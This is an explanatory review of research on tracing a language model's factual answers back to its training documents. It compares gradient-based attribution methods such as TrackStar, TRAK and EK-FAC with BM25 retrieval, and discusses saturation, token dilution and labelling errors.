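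On C4, TrackStar put at least one supporting passage in the top ten for 51.5% of the facts, compared with 84.5% for BM25. But TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability 2.5 times as much as BM25's did. C4 has no annotations, so there is no comparison with a complete set of supporting passages. In a manual check, the entailment model that judged the passages had a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 11%, both too low to explain a gap of 33 percentage points.

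The C4 result bears more directly on what influenced the model, because the model had trained on all of those passages. The T-REx sentences were candidates whether or not the same text appeared in C4. For them, the tail-patch test measures the effect of training the model on a sentence now.

TrackStar kept its lead when the researchers changed the details of the test. When they counted only the first sentence in each list, its score was +1.90%, compared with +0.89% for annotated sentences and +0.81% for BM25. When they reworded the prompts, for example from "was born in the city of:" to "The birthplace of ... is", TrackStar's sentences raised the probability by 0.79% and the annotated ones by 0.39%.

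### What the top-ranked documents contain

Chang and colleagues sorted TrackStar's top ten C4 passages for each query into four groups: passages that entail the fact, mention both entities without entailing it, mention only one entity, or mention neither. They identified the first group with the entailment model and the others by matching strings. They also recorded partial matches, in which a passage contains at least one significant word of an entity's name, such as a surname.

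For facts whose entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the top-ranked passages entail the fact. Another 40% match at least one entity in full or in part, and about 20% have no match. Partial matches are more common for rarer facts.

Some of the 62% of top-ranked passages that contain at least part of the answer may match it only trivially. If the answer is "New York", a passage might count because it contains the word "new", depending on which common words the researchers excluded.

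The examples help show what the passages might contribute. One query asks where Alemayehu Shumye died, and the model correctly answers Addis Ababa, the capital of Ethiopia. TrackStar's first passage is a biography of Alemayehu G. Mariam, a political scientist in California who writes about human rights in Ethiopia. It connects the first name in the query with Ethiopia but contains nothing about Shumye. The second is a reader's comment on a web page called "Addis Ababa Bete Alemayehu Eshete". The comment only praises a song, but the page's title places the first name close to the answer.

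Neither passage would help someone verify where Shumye died, but both could help a language model with little information about him, because someone named Alemayehu is more likely than most people to have died in Addis Ababa. Chang and colleagues suggest that such passages reflect a fallback, in which the model predicts an answer from associations between names and nationalities.

The passage that ranks first for the Disneyland query is about Gerlaw City and Robert Gerlaw. A model could learn two useful patterns from it: a person's full name often follows "is named after", and the person's surname often appears in the name of the place. Both patterns apply to Disneyland. Nothing in the passage favors "Walt" over any other first name, so the model must have learned that elsewhere.

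Some passages are about the right entity but state a different fact. For a query about the native language of the Dutch writer Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the first passage states that he was born in Amsterdam and that his ancestors came from the Netherlands. This does not entail that he spoke Dutch as a child, but most readers would accept it as good evidence that he did.

Chang and colleagues also print the first passage for ten randomly chosen queries. Only one of the ten passages clearly states the queried fact. It is a news item that calls Fran Drescher the star of the television series *Happily Divorced*. For a query about Lars Johansson's language, the first passage is a family record of a Lars Johan Larsson who married a Sofia Johansdotter. For one about Jean-Baptiste Forest's birthplace, it is an article about another Jean-Baptiste, who turned a Stanley Kubrick film into animated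 images.

### How a document can help without stating the fact

The examples suggest that the probability of an answer depends on several things the model has learned, and the fact itself is only one of them. A model can learn that "died in the city of" is followed by a city, that some cities are more common answers than others, which cities are associated with a certain first name, and where this person died. All of these can make the correct answer more likely.

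A calculation with invented numbers shows how they might combine. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of all the alternatives. Suppose the odds of Addis Ababa are 1 to 999 for people in general, the name Alemayehu multiplies them by 500, and what the model has learned about Shumye himself multiplies them by 4.

| What the model has learned | Odds of Addis Ababa | Probability |
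|---|---|---|
| Only how common each city is as an answer | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| Common answers and the first name | about 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Common answers and the fact about Shumye | about 1 to 250 | 0.4% |
| All three | about 2 to 1 | 67% |

The probability would fall from 67% to 33% if training had left out every document that states the fact, and to 0.4% if it had left out every document that links the name with Ethiopia. Documents about other people called Alemayehu can therefore count as influential, just as Shumye's obituary can.

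Wrong answers support the same conclusion. A model that gives a false answer must have got it from something in training, and often no document states the falsehood. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to rank C4 passages for the model's answers to the 1,592 queries it was marked wrong on. For 28.5% of these answers, the top ten passages included one that entailed the answer, often because the answer was also correct. For example, the dataset lists Ricky Gervais as a comedian, and the model called him an actor. But only 7.1% of the top-ranked passages entailed the model's answer, and many of the others were partial matches. TrackStar could have missed passages that state the errors, but most of the errors are more simply explained as guesses from partial information.

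### Gaps in the argument

The calculation shows that documents which do not state the fact can matter a great deal as a group, but not that any one of them should rank above a document that does. Suppose the model learned about the name Alemayehu from 1,000 documents and about Shumye's death from two obituaries. If the documents in each group contributed equally, each document about the name would multiply the odds by only 1.006, while each obituary would double them. A ranking of single documents should then put the two obituaries first.

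The case for individual documents therefore depends on the tail-patch results. These show that TrackStar's documents have more effect on average, but they don't explain why. Chang and colleagues write that it is "not clear why" partial matches sometimes score higher than documents that entail the fact. They consider it plausible that a document which mentions the answer raises the model's general tendency to produce it. One could test this by training on such a document and checking whether the answer also becomes more likely for unrelated people. For Shumye, this could mean asking the model where an invented person called Alemayehu died. Chang and colleagues do not report such a test.

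Part of the difference may also come from when the test takes place. The tail-patch step starts from the finished model, which may have little left to learn from a sentence that states a fact it already knows. The results for right and wrong answers fit this explanation:

| Tail-patch on Wikipedia sentences | Facts the model gets right | Facts the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | +0.69% | +1.42% |
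| Annotated supporting sentences | +0.32% | +1.10% |

The sentences TrackStar selects have more than twice the effect of supporting sentences when the model already gives the right answer, but only 1.3 times the effect when it does not. Supporting sentences may therefore have had a larger share of the influence earlier in training, before the model had learned the facts. This can explain only part of TrackStar's advantage, because its sentences have the larger effect in both cases.

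Some of the top-ranked passages are noise. When asked which city Cadillac was formed in, the model correctly answers Detroit, but TrackStar's first passage is an advertisement for a podcast about what the film character Happy Gilmore did next, with no apparent connection to cars, Detroit or the founding of companies. Chang and colleagues say that entirely irrelevant passages are relatively rare, and that they likely appear because gradients are summed over whole passages and because better passages have small gradients.

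### Evidence from other experiments

No later study seems to have repeated the full experiment by scoring every document in the training corpus of a model this large and testing the effect of the top-ranked documents. Several smaller or differently designed studies test parts of the argument.

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, examined whether models can answer questions about facts that their training text does not seem to contain. They trained eight models with 172 million to 432 million parameters on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For each fact in BEAR, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, they counted the sentences that mention both entities. They then fitted a curve for the probability of a correct answer:

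F(x) = 1 − [ L₀ + x₀ / (1 + x)^α ]

Here x is the number of matching sentences, L₀ is an error rate that no amount of data removes, and α measures how efficiently a model learns from repetition. The fit gave L₀ = 0 and x₀ = 0.88, so with no matching sentences, the curve predicts that the model answers correctly 12% of the time. BEAR offers about 32 options per question on average, so random guessing would probably be right only a few percent of the time.

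The difference could come from answer priors and related facts, which Christoph and colleagues describe as a basis for educated guesses. It could also come from their simple matching method, which misses facts spread over two sentences. The result is compatible with the argument about answer priors, but it doesn't show whether the model guessed well or learned the fact from a document the method missed.

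A retraining experiment gives stronger evidence because it changes the data directly. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, an openly published language model. They chose facts that the model first answered correctly at the end of a short stretch of early training. Then they went back to the start of that stretch, replaced certain documents with unrelated ones and trained again.

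When researchers replaced the documents that mention both entities of a fact, accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always picks the most common answer for the relation. When they replaced every document that mentions either entity, the model did not learn the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case, so the second result was not just due to general damage to the model.

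Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that documents that mention only one of a fact's entities help the model learn that fact. This closely fits the view of Chang and colleagues, and it does not depend on any gradient-based score. Three features of the design weaken the comparison. The model had already been trained on earlier documents, some of which probably stated the facts, so it may have needed little more to answer correctly. The more drastic replacement also changed 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents, compared with 0.5% to 4.7% for the milder one. Finally, the researchers replaced documents in large groups, so they could not tell whether a single document about one entity has more effect than one that states the fact.

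The closest later study of influence rankings is much smaller. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They also trained a second version of each model without the sentences that should teach the tested facts. For each fact the full model had learned, they removed all sentences that mention both of its entities. They also removed sentences that mention only one of them, unless that entity appeared at least 30,000 times in the corpus.

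On Wikipedia, this filtering lowered accuracy on 3,221 facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The full model answered correctly on about 660 of these facts, and the filtered model got 261 of those wrong, so about 60% survived. Some may have survived because the filter did not recognise every way of naming an entity, a limitation that Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge. Others may be guesses based on answer priors. The models had to rank the correct answer first with three different wordings, which makes a lucky guess less likely but does not rule out a consistent preference for a common answer.

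The researchers then ranked training sentences for the facts that the filtered model had lost. They used K-FAC, an influence-function method that approximates the Hessian in more detail than TrackStar does. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Other sentences contained a phrase such as "capital of" with a different answer or no relevant entity. The results broadly resemble what Chang and colleagues found, although the models are far smaller and the candidates are a sample of about 5 million sentences.

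Sindlinger and colleagues consider this partly reasonable, since sentences with one entity are much more common than sentences with both. But 22% of the top-ranked sentences, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", had no finite verb. The researchers attribute these to the scoring, which scales every gradient to unit length and so gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. They did not train on the sentences with one entity to see whether the answers changed, so their study shows that such sentences rank highly but does not establish that they shape the answers.

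They also cite a study by Ruis and colleagues, which found supporting documents in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases for models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The mismatch therefore also appears in larger models, but the low ranks of supporting documents do not show that the documents ranked above them had more influence.

Other results suggest that the mismatch depends on the test and the method. In *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, the methods found the relevant examples more often than BM25 did after the researchers changed the labels so that shared words no longer revealed which examples were relevant. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts, which the model could have learned only from the documents that state them. TrackStar still recovered fewer than 35% of those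 documents.

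## The view that the scores miss supporting documents through error

Supporting documents could also rank low because gradient-based scores underestimate what a model learned from them. Akyürek and colleagues raised this possibility in 2022. They fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia sentences and tried to trace its answers back to them. If the model could already produce a fact before fine-tuning, training on sentences that stated it changed the model little, so a tracing method had little influence to detect. Even when fine-tuning changed a wrong answer into a right one, the model might already have ranked the right answer a close second.

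They therefore made a second dataset, with 50,000 invented facts about 5,000 invented entities. Each entity has four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so a supporting sentence may share few words with the query. The gradient-based methods had done worse than BM25 on real facts but were much more competitive on the invented ones, especially when the wording varied. Some of the gap on real facts may come from testing the scores on facts that give them little to detect.

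### Saturation

A similar problem arises when the model has learned a fact from the very documents that researchers hope to find. The ordinary loss on a token, known as cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. Yu and colleagues compare it with the *negative log-odds*, which is TRAK's log-odds with the sign reversed:

L_CE = −log p

L_NLO = −log[p / (1 − p)]

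The derivative of the first with respect to p is −1/p, and the derivative of the second is −1/[p(1 − p)]. Dividing one by the other leaves 1 − p, so the two gradients are related by

∇L_CE = (1 − p) ∇L_NLO

For a single token, the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. The cross-entropy gradient is half as long as the other at p = 0.5 and a hundredth as long at p = 0.99. The prediction error, which is one of the two factors in a gradient product, shrinks in the same way. Its length also depends a little on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong tokens:

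| Probability of the correct token | 1 − p | Length of the error, cross-entropy | Length of the error, negative log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 to 0.71 | 1.00 to 1.41 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.010 to 0.014 | 1.00 to 1.41 |

The better the model has learned a fact from a document, the less the words that state the fact add to the document's score. Suppose a review taught the model that *21st Century Breakdown* is a punk rock album, and the model now gives "punk" a probability of 0.99 where the word appears in the review. The word then counts about a fiftieth as much as it would at a probability of 0.5. The reviewer's surname, which the model cannot predict, keeps almost its full weight.

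The query's gradient contains the same factor, but if the answer is a single token, the factor multiplies every document's score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. Scaling gradients to unit length helped the sentence about the novelist in the example with three cities because only one token in that sentence counted. It does not solve the problem for a web page, where hundreds of tokens are all divided by the same length, so a confidently predicted token remains weak compared with the rest of the page.

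Results from Chang and colleagues suggest that saturation also affects pretraining, but they do not show a large effect. On the T-REx sentences, TrackStar's MRR was 0.379 for facts the model got wrong and 0.358 for facts it got right. For the uncorrected dot product, the figures were 0.086 and 0.055. BM25, which does not use the model, scored almost the same on both groups (0.593 and 0.591). The differences are in the expected direction but much too small to close the gap with BM25. This comparison could understate saturation in the documents, because a model that answers a short prompt wrongly may still confidently predict the correct answer in a full sentence with more clues.

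### A benchmark with known sources

Nobody knows for certain which documents a model learned a real fact from. Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark to remove this uncertainty. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, on invented facts, which it could learn only from the documents they supplied. BM25 beats gradient-based methods on some earlier benchmarks but can lose to them on others, including *DATE-LM*, and these benchmarks differ in too many ways to explain why. Yu and colleagues therefore change one property of the training data at a time.

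In the first task, each fact is a function that always returns the same value. For example, f7 returns v7 whatever number it receives. Both names are tokens new to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, another language model, wrote documents of 109 to 170 words about each function in seven styles, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. A typical query is "The output of f7(67) is". The documents never contain the phrase "the output of" or any of the numbers used in the queries, so the model cannot answer by repeating a sentence from them.

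In one version of this task, the researchers added one distractor for every document about a function. A distractor is a single line, such as "The output of g7(35) is v7", that copies the query's wording and ends in the same answer but is about a different function.

The second task uses invented rules for sorting objects. One rule sends luggage with a red strap to a queue called Birch and all other luggage to a queue called Cedar. Each document states a rule and lists eight cases. The query describes an object using a noun and a combination of properties that appear in none of the documents.

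The models learned the facts. With at least five documents per function and no distractors, they answered every test question correctly. On the sorting rules, where guessing would give 50%, accuracy rose from 69% with three documents per rule to 96% with fifty.

If a fact has N supporting documents, *Recall@N* is the share of them that a method places in its top N. A perfect ranking always scores 1, and a random one would score 0.02 here, or 0.01 with distractors. The table gives the results for 50 functions. Grad-Dot is the plain dot product of gradients from the finished model. EK-FAC is an influence-function method that refines K-FAC's approximation of the Hessian.

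| Method | 1 document per fact | 10 documents | 50 documents | 1 document, with distractors | 10 documents, with distractors | 50 documents, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TRAK, larger projection | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
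| Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

TRAK's recall falls from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents per fact rises from 1 to 50, and distractors reduce it to almost zero. Part of the first drop occurs because the standard version compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers. With 126,976 numbers, recall falls only to 0.51.

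Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps almost constant, so a model with one document per fact trained on that document 200 times, while a model with fifty trained on each of them four times. The drop may therefore reflect both redundancy and fewer repetitions of each document. Redundancy makes each document less necessary, but a document about another function should matter even less, so a good estimate of influence should still rank the fifty first.

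EK-FAC's advantage over Grad-Dot suggests that a poor approximation of the Hessian causes some of the error. But a better approximation doesn't guarantee a better estimate of what would happen without a document. The influence function's assumptions don't hold for real networks. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the usual repairs make the calculation possible but change what the result estimates.

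A score can also be informative despite low recall. TRAK's average recall without distractors was 0.36, yet a randomly chosen supporting document outranked a randomly chosen other document about 80% of the time. The supporting documents tended to rank fairly high, but often below the top results that a researcher would read.

### Dilution

Yu and colleagues looked for the missing signal by splitting each document's score into contributions from its tokens. A document about a function contains about 240 tokens, and only a few of them show what the function returns. The standard score averages over all the tokens, so many small accidental matches can outweigh the few useful ones.

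With the cross-entropy loss, even the highest-scoring tokens were mostly the wrong ones. In the documents about functions, the answer token appeared among the ten highest-scoring tokens between 0.2 and 1.3 times as often as it would by chance. In one document about a sorting rule, the names of objects scored highest, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500 for a query about that rule.

The researchers made two changes. They replaced the cross-entropy gradient of each token with the negative log-odds gradient, which removes the factor 1 − p. They also averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. An invented example shows why both changes may be necessary. Document A supports the fact. It has one telling token with a probability of 0.99 and a match of 1 with the query before the factor 1 − p applies. Its other 99 tokens have a probability of 0.5 and a match of 0.02 each.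 Document B is irrelevant, and all of its 100 tokens have a probability of 0.5 and a match of 0.03. For simplicity, the second change keeps only the highest token:

| Score | Document A (supports the fact) | Document B (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, average of all tokens | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Cross-entropy, highest token only | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Negative log-odds, average of all tokens | 0.0298 | 0.0300 |
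| Negative log-odds, highest token only | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Document A ranks first only when we both remove the factor 1 − p and keep only the highest-scoring token. Keeping only the highest-scoring token doesn't help while cross-entropy makes the telling token as weak as the others. Removing the factor restores that token's strength, but averaging then spreads its effect over the whole document.

The real results were similar on the task with distractors. The figures below are recall for Grad-Dot on one model per task, each with fifty documents per fact:

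| Task | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top ten tokens | Negative log-odds, all tokens | Negative log-odds, top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 0.11 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Sorting rules | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

Without distractors, changing the loss is enough. With distractors, recall rises from 0.01 to 0.30 or 0.35 with one change and to 1.00 with both. Either change alone helps less in other models with distractors. In those models, Grad-Dot's recall, averaged over all numbers of documents per fact, is 0.14 with the top ten tokens alone, 0.05 with the log-odds alone and 0.99 with both. Averaged over all three tasks and all training set sizes, the combination raised recall by 35 percentage points for TrackStar and 72 for Grad-Dot, and four other methods had gains between these.

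The token scores changed as the explanation predicts. In the task without distractors, the answer token's share of the top ten places with the log-odds was 5.1 to 11 times what chance would give. The document about a sorting rule rose from 1,499th to 12th, and its highest scores shifted from the names of objects to the words for the outcome.

Using earlier checkpoints could also reduce saturation, because the model has learned the facts less well by then. TracIn used eight checkpoints in this benchmark and had an average recall of 0.21 on the functions, compared with 0.07 for Grad-Dot. With the log-odds, it reached 1.00 even without selecting tokens. The first checkpoint came after an eighth of the training, by which point the model may already have predicted many of the telling tokens well.

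*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) finds important tokens in another way, by comparing the log-probabilities that two updated versions of the model give to each token in a training document. In one factual example, the phrase "centered on the city of Rome" stands out. To a first approximation, however, a change in log-probability contains the same factor 1 − p, so this measure may also miss informative tokens that the model predicts confidently.

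### Short documents and document-wide weights

Distractors rank highly partly because they are short. Averaging over tokens divides a distractor's score by about 12 and the score of a document about a function by about 240. When Yu and colleagues summed the tokens' log-odds scores instead of averaging them, average recall with distractors rose from 0.05 to 0.85 for Grad-Dot and from 0.18 to 0.99 for EK-FAC. Much of the failure that remained after changing the loss therefore came from averaging the token scores.

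A further problem is that TRAK multiplies each document's score by a single factor, the average of 1 − p. This factor was about 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors and 0.007 to 0.009 for the documents about functions, which the model had memorised. It therefore raised the distractors' scores about twentyfold relative to those documents, enough to put a distractor first for every query.

Selecting tokens did not help TrackStar when there were distractors. Its average recall was 0.18 with the log-odds over all tokens and 0.13 with the top ten. Yu and colleagues suspect that scaling gradients to unit length still favours short documents, but they did not test this. They also used a simpler version of TrackStar, without the second-moment correction or the table computed from the queries. That table lowers the scores of template matches, so the full method might have handled the distractors better.

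### An earlier test of the log-odds

Chang and colleagues had already tried replacing the ordinary loss with the log-odds in TrackStar, and it made almost no difference. MRR on the T-REx sentences was 0.293 with the log-odds and 0.295 with the ordinary loss. A third version, which used the gradient of the correct token's raw score, scored 0.288.

This result need not conflict with the improvement in the new benchmark. Chang and colleagues converted each token's log-odds gradient back into a loss gradient, which restores the factor that Yu and colleagues remove. The two versions of TrackStar therefore calculated almost the same score in different ways, so the test could not show what happens without the conversion.

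TRAK's poor result on T-REx is harder to reconcile with the benefit of removing the factor. Chang and colleagues first applied a single factor to each document, but it varied only between 0.6 and 1.0 across the sentences and had little effect, so this version was close to using unconverted log-odds. TRAK's MRR improved when they applied the factor token by token. In that setting, giving confident tokens their full weight made the ranking much worse.

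The difference may depend on which tokens the model predicts confidently. In ordinary text, these tokens include many word endings, common words and set phrases, which are unrelated to the query. In the new benchmark, the model had read the documents between 4 and 200 times, so it had probably also learned to predict many of the tokens relevant to the query confidently. A supporting document also had to outrank at most a few thousand others in the benchmark, compared with 19.6 million sentences in T-REx, where accidental matches are much more likely. TRAK did not scale its gradients to unit length or select the top tokens, so its failure does not show how well both changes together would work on a pretrained model.

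### Long and repetitive pages

Repetition can raise a web page's score. In the "Présent" example, where the correct answer is French, the page that TrackStar ranked third for the model's answer repeatedly mentions "English" but has nothing to do with "Présent". Chang and colleagues suspect that such small matches add up across a passage.

Scaling gradients to unit length removes the advantage of pages with large gradients, but pages that repeat themselves can still rank too high. Suppose each sentence in a page has a gradient of length 1, and gradients of unrelated sentences are at right angles to each other. One page has a supporting sentence, whose cosine with the query is 0.6, and fifteen unrelated sentences. The page's total gradient has a length of 4, so its cosine with the query is 0.6 / 4 = 0.15. Another page repeats a loosely related sentence, whose cosine is 0.2, sixteen times. Repetition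 makes the total gradient longer but doesn't change its direction, so this page's cosine is still 0.2 and it ranks above the page with the supporting sentence.

Cross-entropy should reduce this advantage somewhat, because a language model can copy a sentence it has just read and so predicts later repetitions with more confidence. Using the log-odds would give those repetitions full weight again. If "English" appears ten times, it could fill all ten places when a method keeps only the top ten tokens. The changes that worked in the benchmark might therefore make a page like this rank even higher.

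Chang and colleagues also suggest that the "Présent" passage may strengthen the model's tendency to answer "English", so its high rank may not be entirely an error. Their tail-patch results are averages over many documents and do not show how this passage affects the model.

### How far the benchmark results extend

The benchmark shows that gradients can contain a strong signal from supporting documents even when the standard score does not reveal it. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens in pretraining. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a single task, and training on so few documents damaged its other abilities. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, the original model scored 49.5%. Models tested after training on the functions scored 31.5% without distractors and 19.7% with them. Chang and colleagues' model was trained on each passage only twice, so it may predict the telling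 words in a supporting passage with much less confidence. If so, removing the factor 1 − p would help less.

Every answer in the benchmark is also a single token. With a longer answer such as "Addis Ababa", the model might be uncertain about the first token and almost certain about the rest. The factor 1 − p would then change the relative weights of the query's tokens, which could change the ranking. Researchers must also choose how many tokens to keep in each document. The best number was larger for the sorting rules than for the functions, and researchers have no direct way to find it without known supporting documents.

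BM25's average recall was 1.00 on the functions, 0.96 with distractors and 1.00 on the sorting rules, where the best gradient-based method reached only 0.55 after both changes. BM25 benefits from words that identify the right documents almost perfectly, such as the name of a function, but it can lose this advantage when the wording changes. *FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that paraphrasing sharply reduced both BM25's precision (the share of retrieved documents that are correct) and its recall. The same study found that TracIn, a gradient-based method, also missed supporting examples when their questions and answers had a different form from the query.

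In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier offer a dataset that makes word matching less useful. It contains 3,537 invented Wikipedia-style articles, along with paraphrases and "anti-documents", which stay close to an article's topic without supporting the answer. Such a dataset would be a harder test of whether improved gradient scores find supporting documents that a search engine misses.

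Even when a method finds the supporting documents, other documents may also have affected the answer. The distractor "The output of g7(35) is v7" has the query's wording and the right answer, so training on it could make v7 more likely after a question about f7. Yu and colleagues count it as a mistake because it does not state the fact. The models learned the functions perfectly without distractors and less reliably with them, so the distractors were unnecessary, but this result does not show how each one changed the probability of the answer.

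Removing the factor 1 − p also changes what the score estimates. The cross-entropy gradient describes the effect of another training step, and a token that the model already predicts with near certainty contributes little to that step. Yu and colleagues adopted the log-odds after finding that TRAK recovered more supporting documents without its factor. Better recall on the benchmark is therefore evidence that the new score finds supporting documents. Only their separate removal tests measure whether it finds influential ones, and those tests also favour the log-odds.

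## The view that the tests count the wrong documents

Park and colleagues question the tests rather than the scores. MRR and Recall@10 measure only how well a method retrieves the documents that a benchmark lists as support. Researchers use such lists partly because retraining is expensive. Bergson's *Evaluation*, a documentation page for attribution software, calls retrieving entailing documents a "proxy evaluation" for models too large to retrain many times.

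The size of the gap could therefore depend on which documents a test accepts and how many words those documents share with the query. BM25 finds documents only through shared words, so if supporting documents almost always repeat the query's words, BM25 will do well whether or not those documents influenced the model.

### Real facts and invented facts

The two datasets that Akyürek and colleagues made in 2022 differ a great deal in how much wording the queries share with their supporting sentences. For real facts, the queries are template sentences about the same triples that T-REx annotates, so a query and its supporting sentences tend to use the same names. The dataset of invented facts varies the entities' names and has two phrasings for each of its 37 relations, such as "was born in" and "'s birth place is".

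The table gives the best result for each method. The last column is the share of the top ten examples that support the fact.

| Method | MRR, real facts | MRR, invented facts | Supporting share of top ten, invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-Target (same answer) | 0.145 | 0.365 | 30% |
| BM25 | 0.776 | 0.877 | 52% |
| Similarity of hidden states | 0.643 | 0.996 | 97% |
| TracIn | 0.624 | 1.000 | 99.5% |

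BM25 leads TracIn by 15 points on real facts but trails it by 12 on invented ones. Its lead on real facts is smaller when measured by Recall@10, where BM25 scored 0.61 and TracIn 0.58.

BM25's lead on real facts is more secure than TracIn's lead on invented facts. Each query's candidate pool contains BM25's top 100, so leaving out the other examples hardly affects BM25's result, but TracIn's MRR is only an upper limit. In a full ranking, BM25 would keep its lead and could extend it, while TracIn could lose its lead. The pool for an invented fact holds about 360 of 3.19 million examples. If TracIn scored one in 100,000 of the others above the best supporting example, about 32 would rank ahead of it, and the query's reciprocal rank would fall from 1 to 0.03.

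The second dataset also changes more than the wording. Its facts are new to the model, which reduces saturation, and the answer reveals more about the fact, since a baseline that recognises only the answer has an MRR of 0.365 instead of 0.145. BM25 was also at a disadvantage because the researchers split text into words only at spaces, so it treated "entity-4" and "4-entity" as unrelated words. Splitting at hyphens as well would have let it match the number. The model's own tokens are often smaller than words, which may be why similarity of hidden states did almost as well as TracIn without using gradients.

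Novelty alone probably doesn't explain BM25's lower rank in the 2022 dataset. The functions that Yu and colleagues invented were also new to their model, but BM25 found nearly all the supporting documents. Each of those functions had one fixed name, so the variation in names in the 2022 dataset is a likelier explanation.

Another result from the real facts suggests that a high MRR doesn't always mean that a method has traced where a model learned something. Whether the model learned a fact in its original training or in fine-tuning, TracIn did better with checkpoints from the other stage. For facts learned in the original training, its MRR was 0.64 with the fine-tuning checkpoints and 0.54 with the original ones. Saturation can't explain that difference, because the model already knew those facts when fine-tuning began. Part of TracIn's success on this test may reflect similarity between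 sentences about the same things.

### Labels that follow shared words

T-REx's annotations are partly automatic, and some of its labels accept weak evidence. For the query about Kenneth Leighton's instrument, the top three examples that BM25 found for Akyürek and colleagues are versions of one sentence with different words blanked out. The sentence states that the composer Kenneth Leighton wrote a prize-winning fantasia for piano. A composer can write for an instrument without playing it, but the dataset counts all three examples as support, so BM25 gets a perfect score on this query for finding a sentence that mentions both Leighton and the piano.

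Chang and colleagues strengthen this tendency by also accepting sentences that merely name both entities in an abstract containing the fact. They found many false negatives without this step, because T-REx leaves many mentions of entities unannotated, but they acknowledge that it slightly biases the labels towards matching words. They also ignore annotations on pronouns, because a sentence that begins with "she" does not by itself identify the person it is about.

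An invented abstract shows the effect: "Anna Berg is a Swedish painter. She was born in Uppsala. A museum in Uppsala owns most of Anna Berg's work." For a query about Berg's birthplace, only the third sentence counts as support, because it names both Berg and Uppsala and the abstract contains the fact. The second sentence states the birthplace but doesn't count. BM25 would also rank the third sentence highest, since it shares both the name and the answer with the query.

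Some queries are also faulty. In "City is located in the following country", a common noun is treated as a name, and the dataset lists Finland as the answer. Another query names Victoria Park without specifying which one. The listed answer is Australia, so a passage about the Victoria Park in London does not support it.

### Errors in the entailment model

The entailment model scored each C4 passage using a sliding window of three sentences and kept the highest score, so it could miss a fact spread over a longer stretch. Chang and colleagues manually checked 100 passages that the model had accepted and 100 that it had rejected, without knowing which were which. They found a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 11%, which amounts to 24 errors if each rate is a share of its hundred passages. Of the errors, 54% were borderline cases in which a passage implies the fact but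 may not strictly entail it.

Rates of this size look too small to explain the 33-point difference in Recall@10 between BM25 and TrackStar. However, they apply to single passages, and Recall@10 requires only one supporting passage among ten. Suppose that 11% of all rejected passages really support the fact, and that the errors are independent. The chance that a list of ten rejected passages contains at least one supporting passage is

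1 − 0.89¹⁰ = 0.69

TrackStar's Recall@10 would then rise from 0.515 to about 0.85, and BM25's from 0.845 to about 0.95. The gap would shrink from 33 points to about 10.

The real effect is probably smaller. Errors are likely to cluster on certain queries, which leaves fewer lists to correct, and the calculation ignores false positives; correcting for those would lower both figures. But missed passages could still account for a substantial part of the gap on C4. They can't explain the gap on the T-REx sentences (Recall@10 was 0.773 for BM25 and 0.496 for TrackStar), because the entailment model wasn't used to produce those labels.

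### Evidence that falls short of entailment

Better labelling would not settle how to treat the borderline cases. TrackStar's first passage for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema is a family record. It places his birth in Amsterdam in 1877 and his ancestors in the Netherlands, but it does not mention a language.

Inferring "Dutch" from this passage takes two steps. The first, that Amsterdam is in the Netherlands, is certain. The second, that a child born there to a Dutch family in 1877 would have grown up speaking Dutch, is only very likely, because the family could have spoken another language at home. The Honolulu example requires only the first kind of step. The Honolulu sentence therefore counts as support under the definition, but the family record does not, and Chang and colleagues list the record as non-entailing.

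The decision can change this query's score considerably. The query would score 1 if the family record counted, but 0.2 if it didn't and the first passage that strictly entails the answer were at rank 5.

Looser labels would not necessarily favour TrackStar, though. The record contains the writer's full name, which is rare, so BM25 would probably rank it highly too. Accepting such passages could raise both scores and leave the gap between them about the same.

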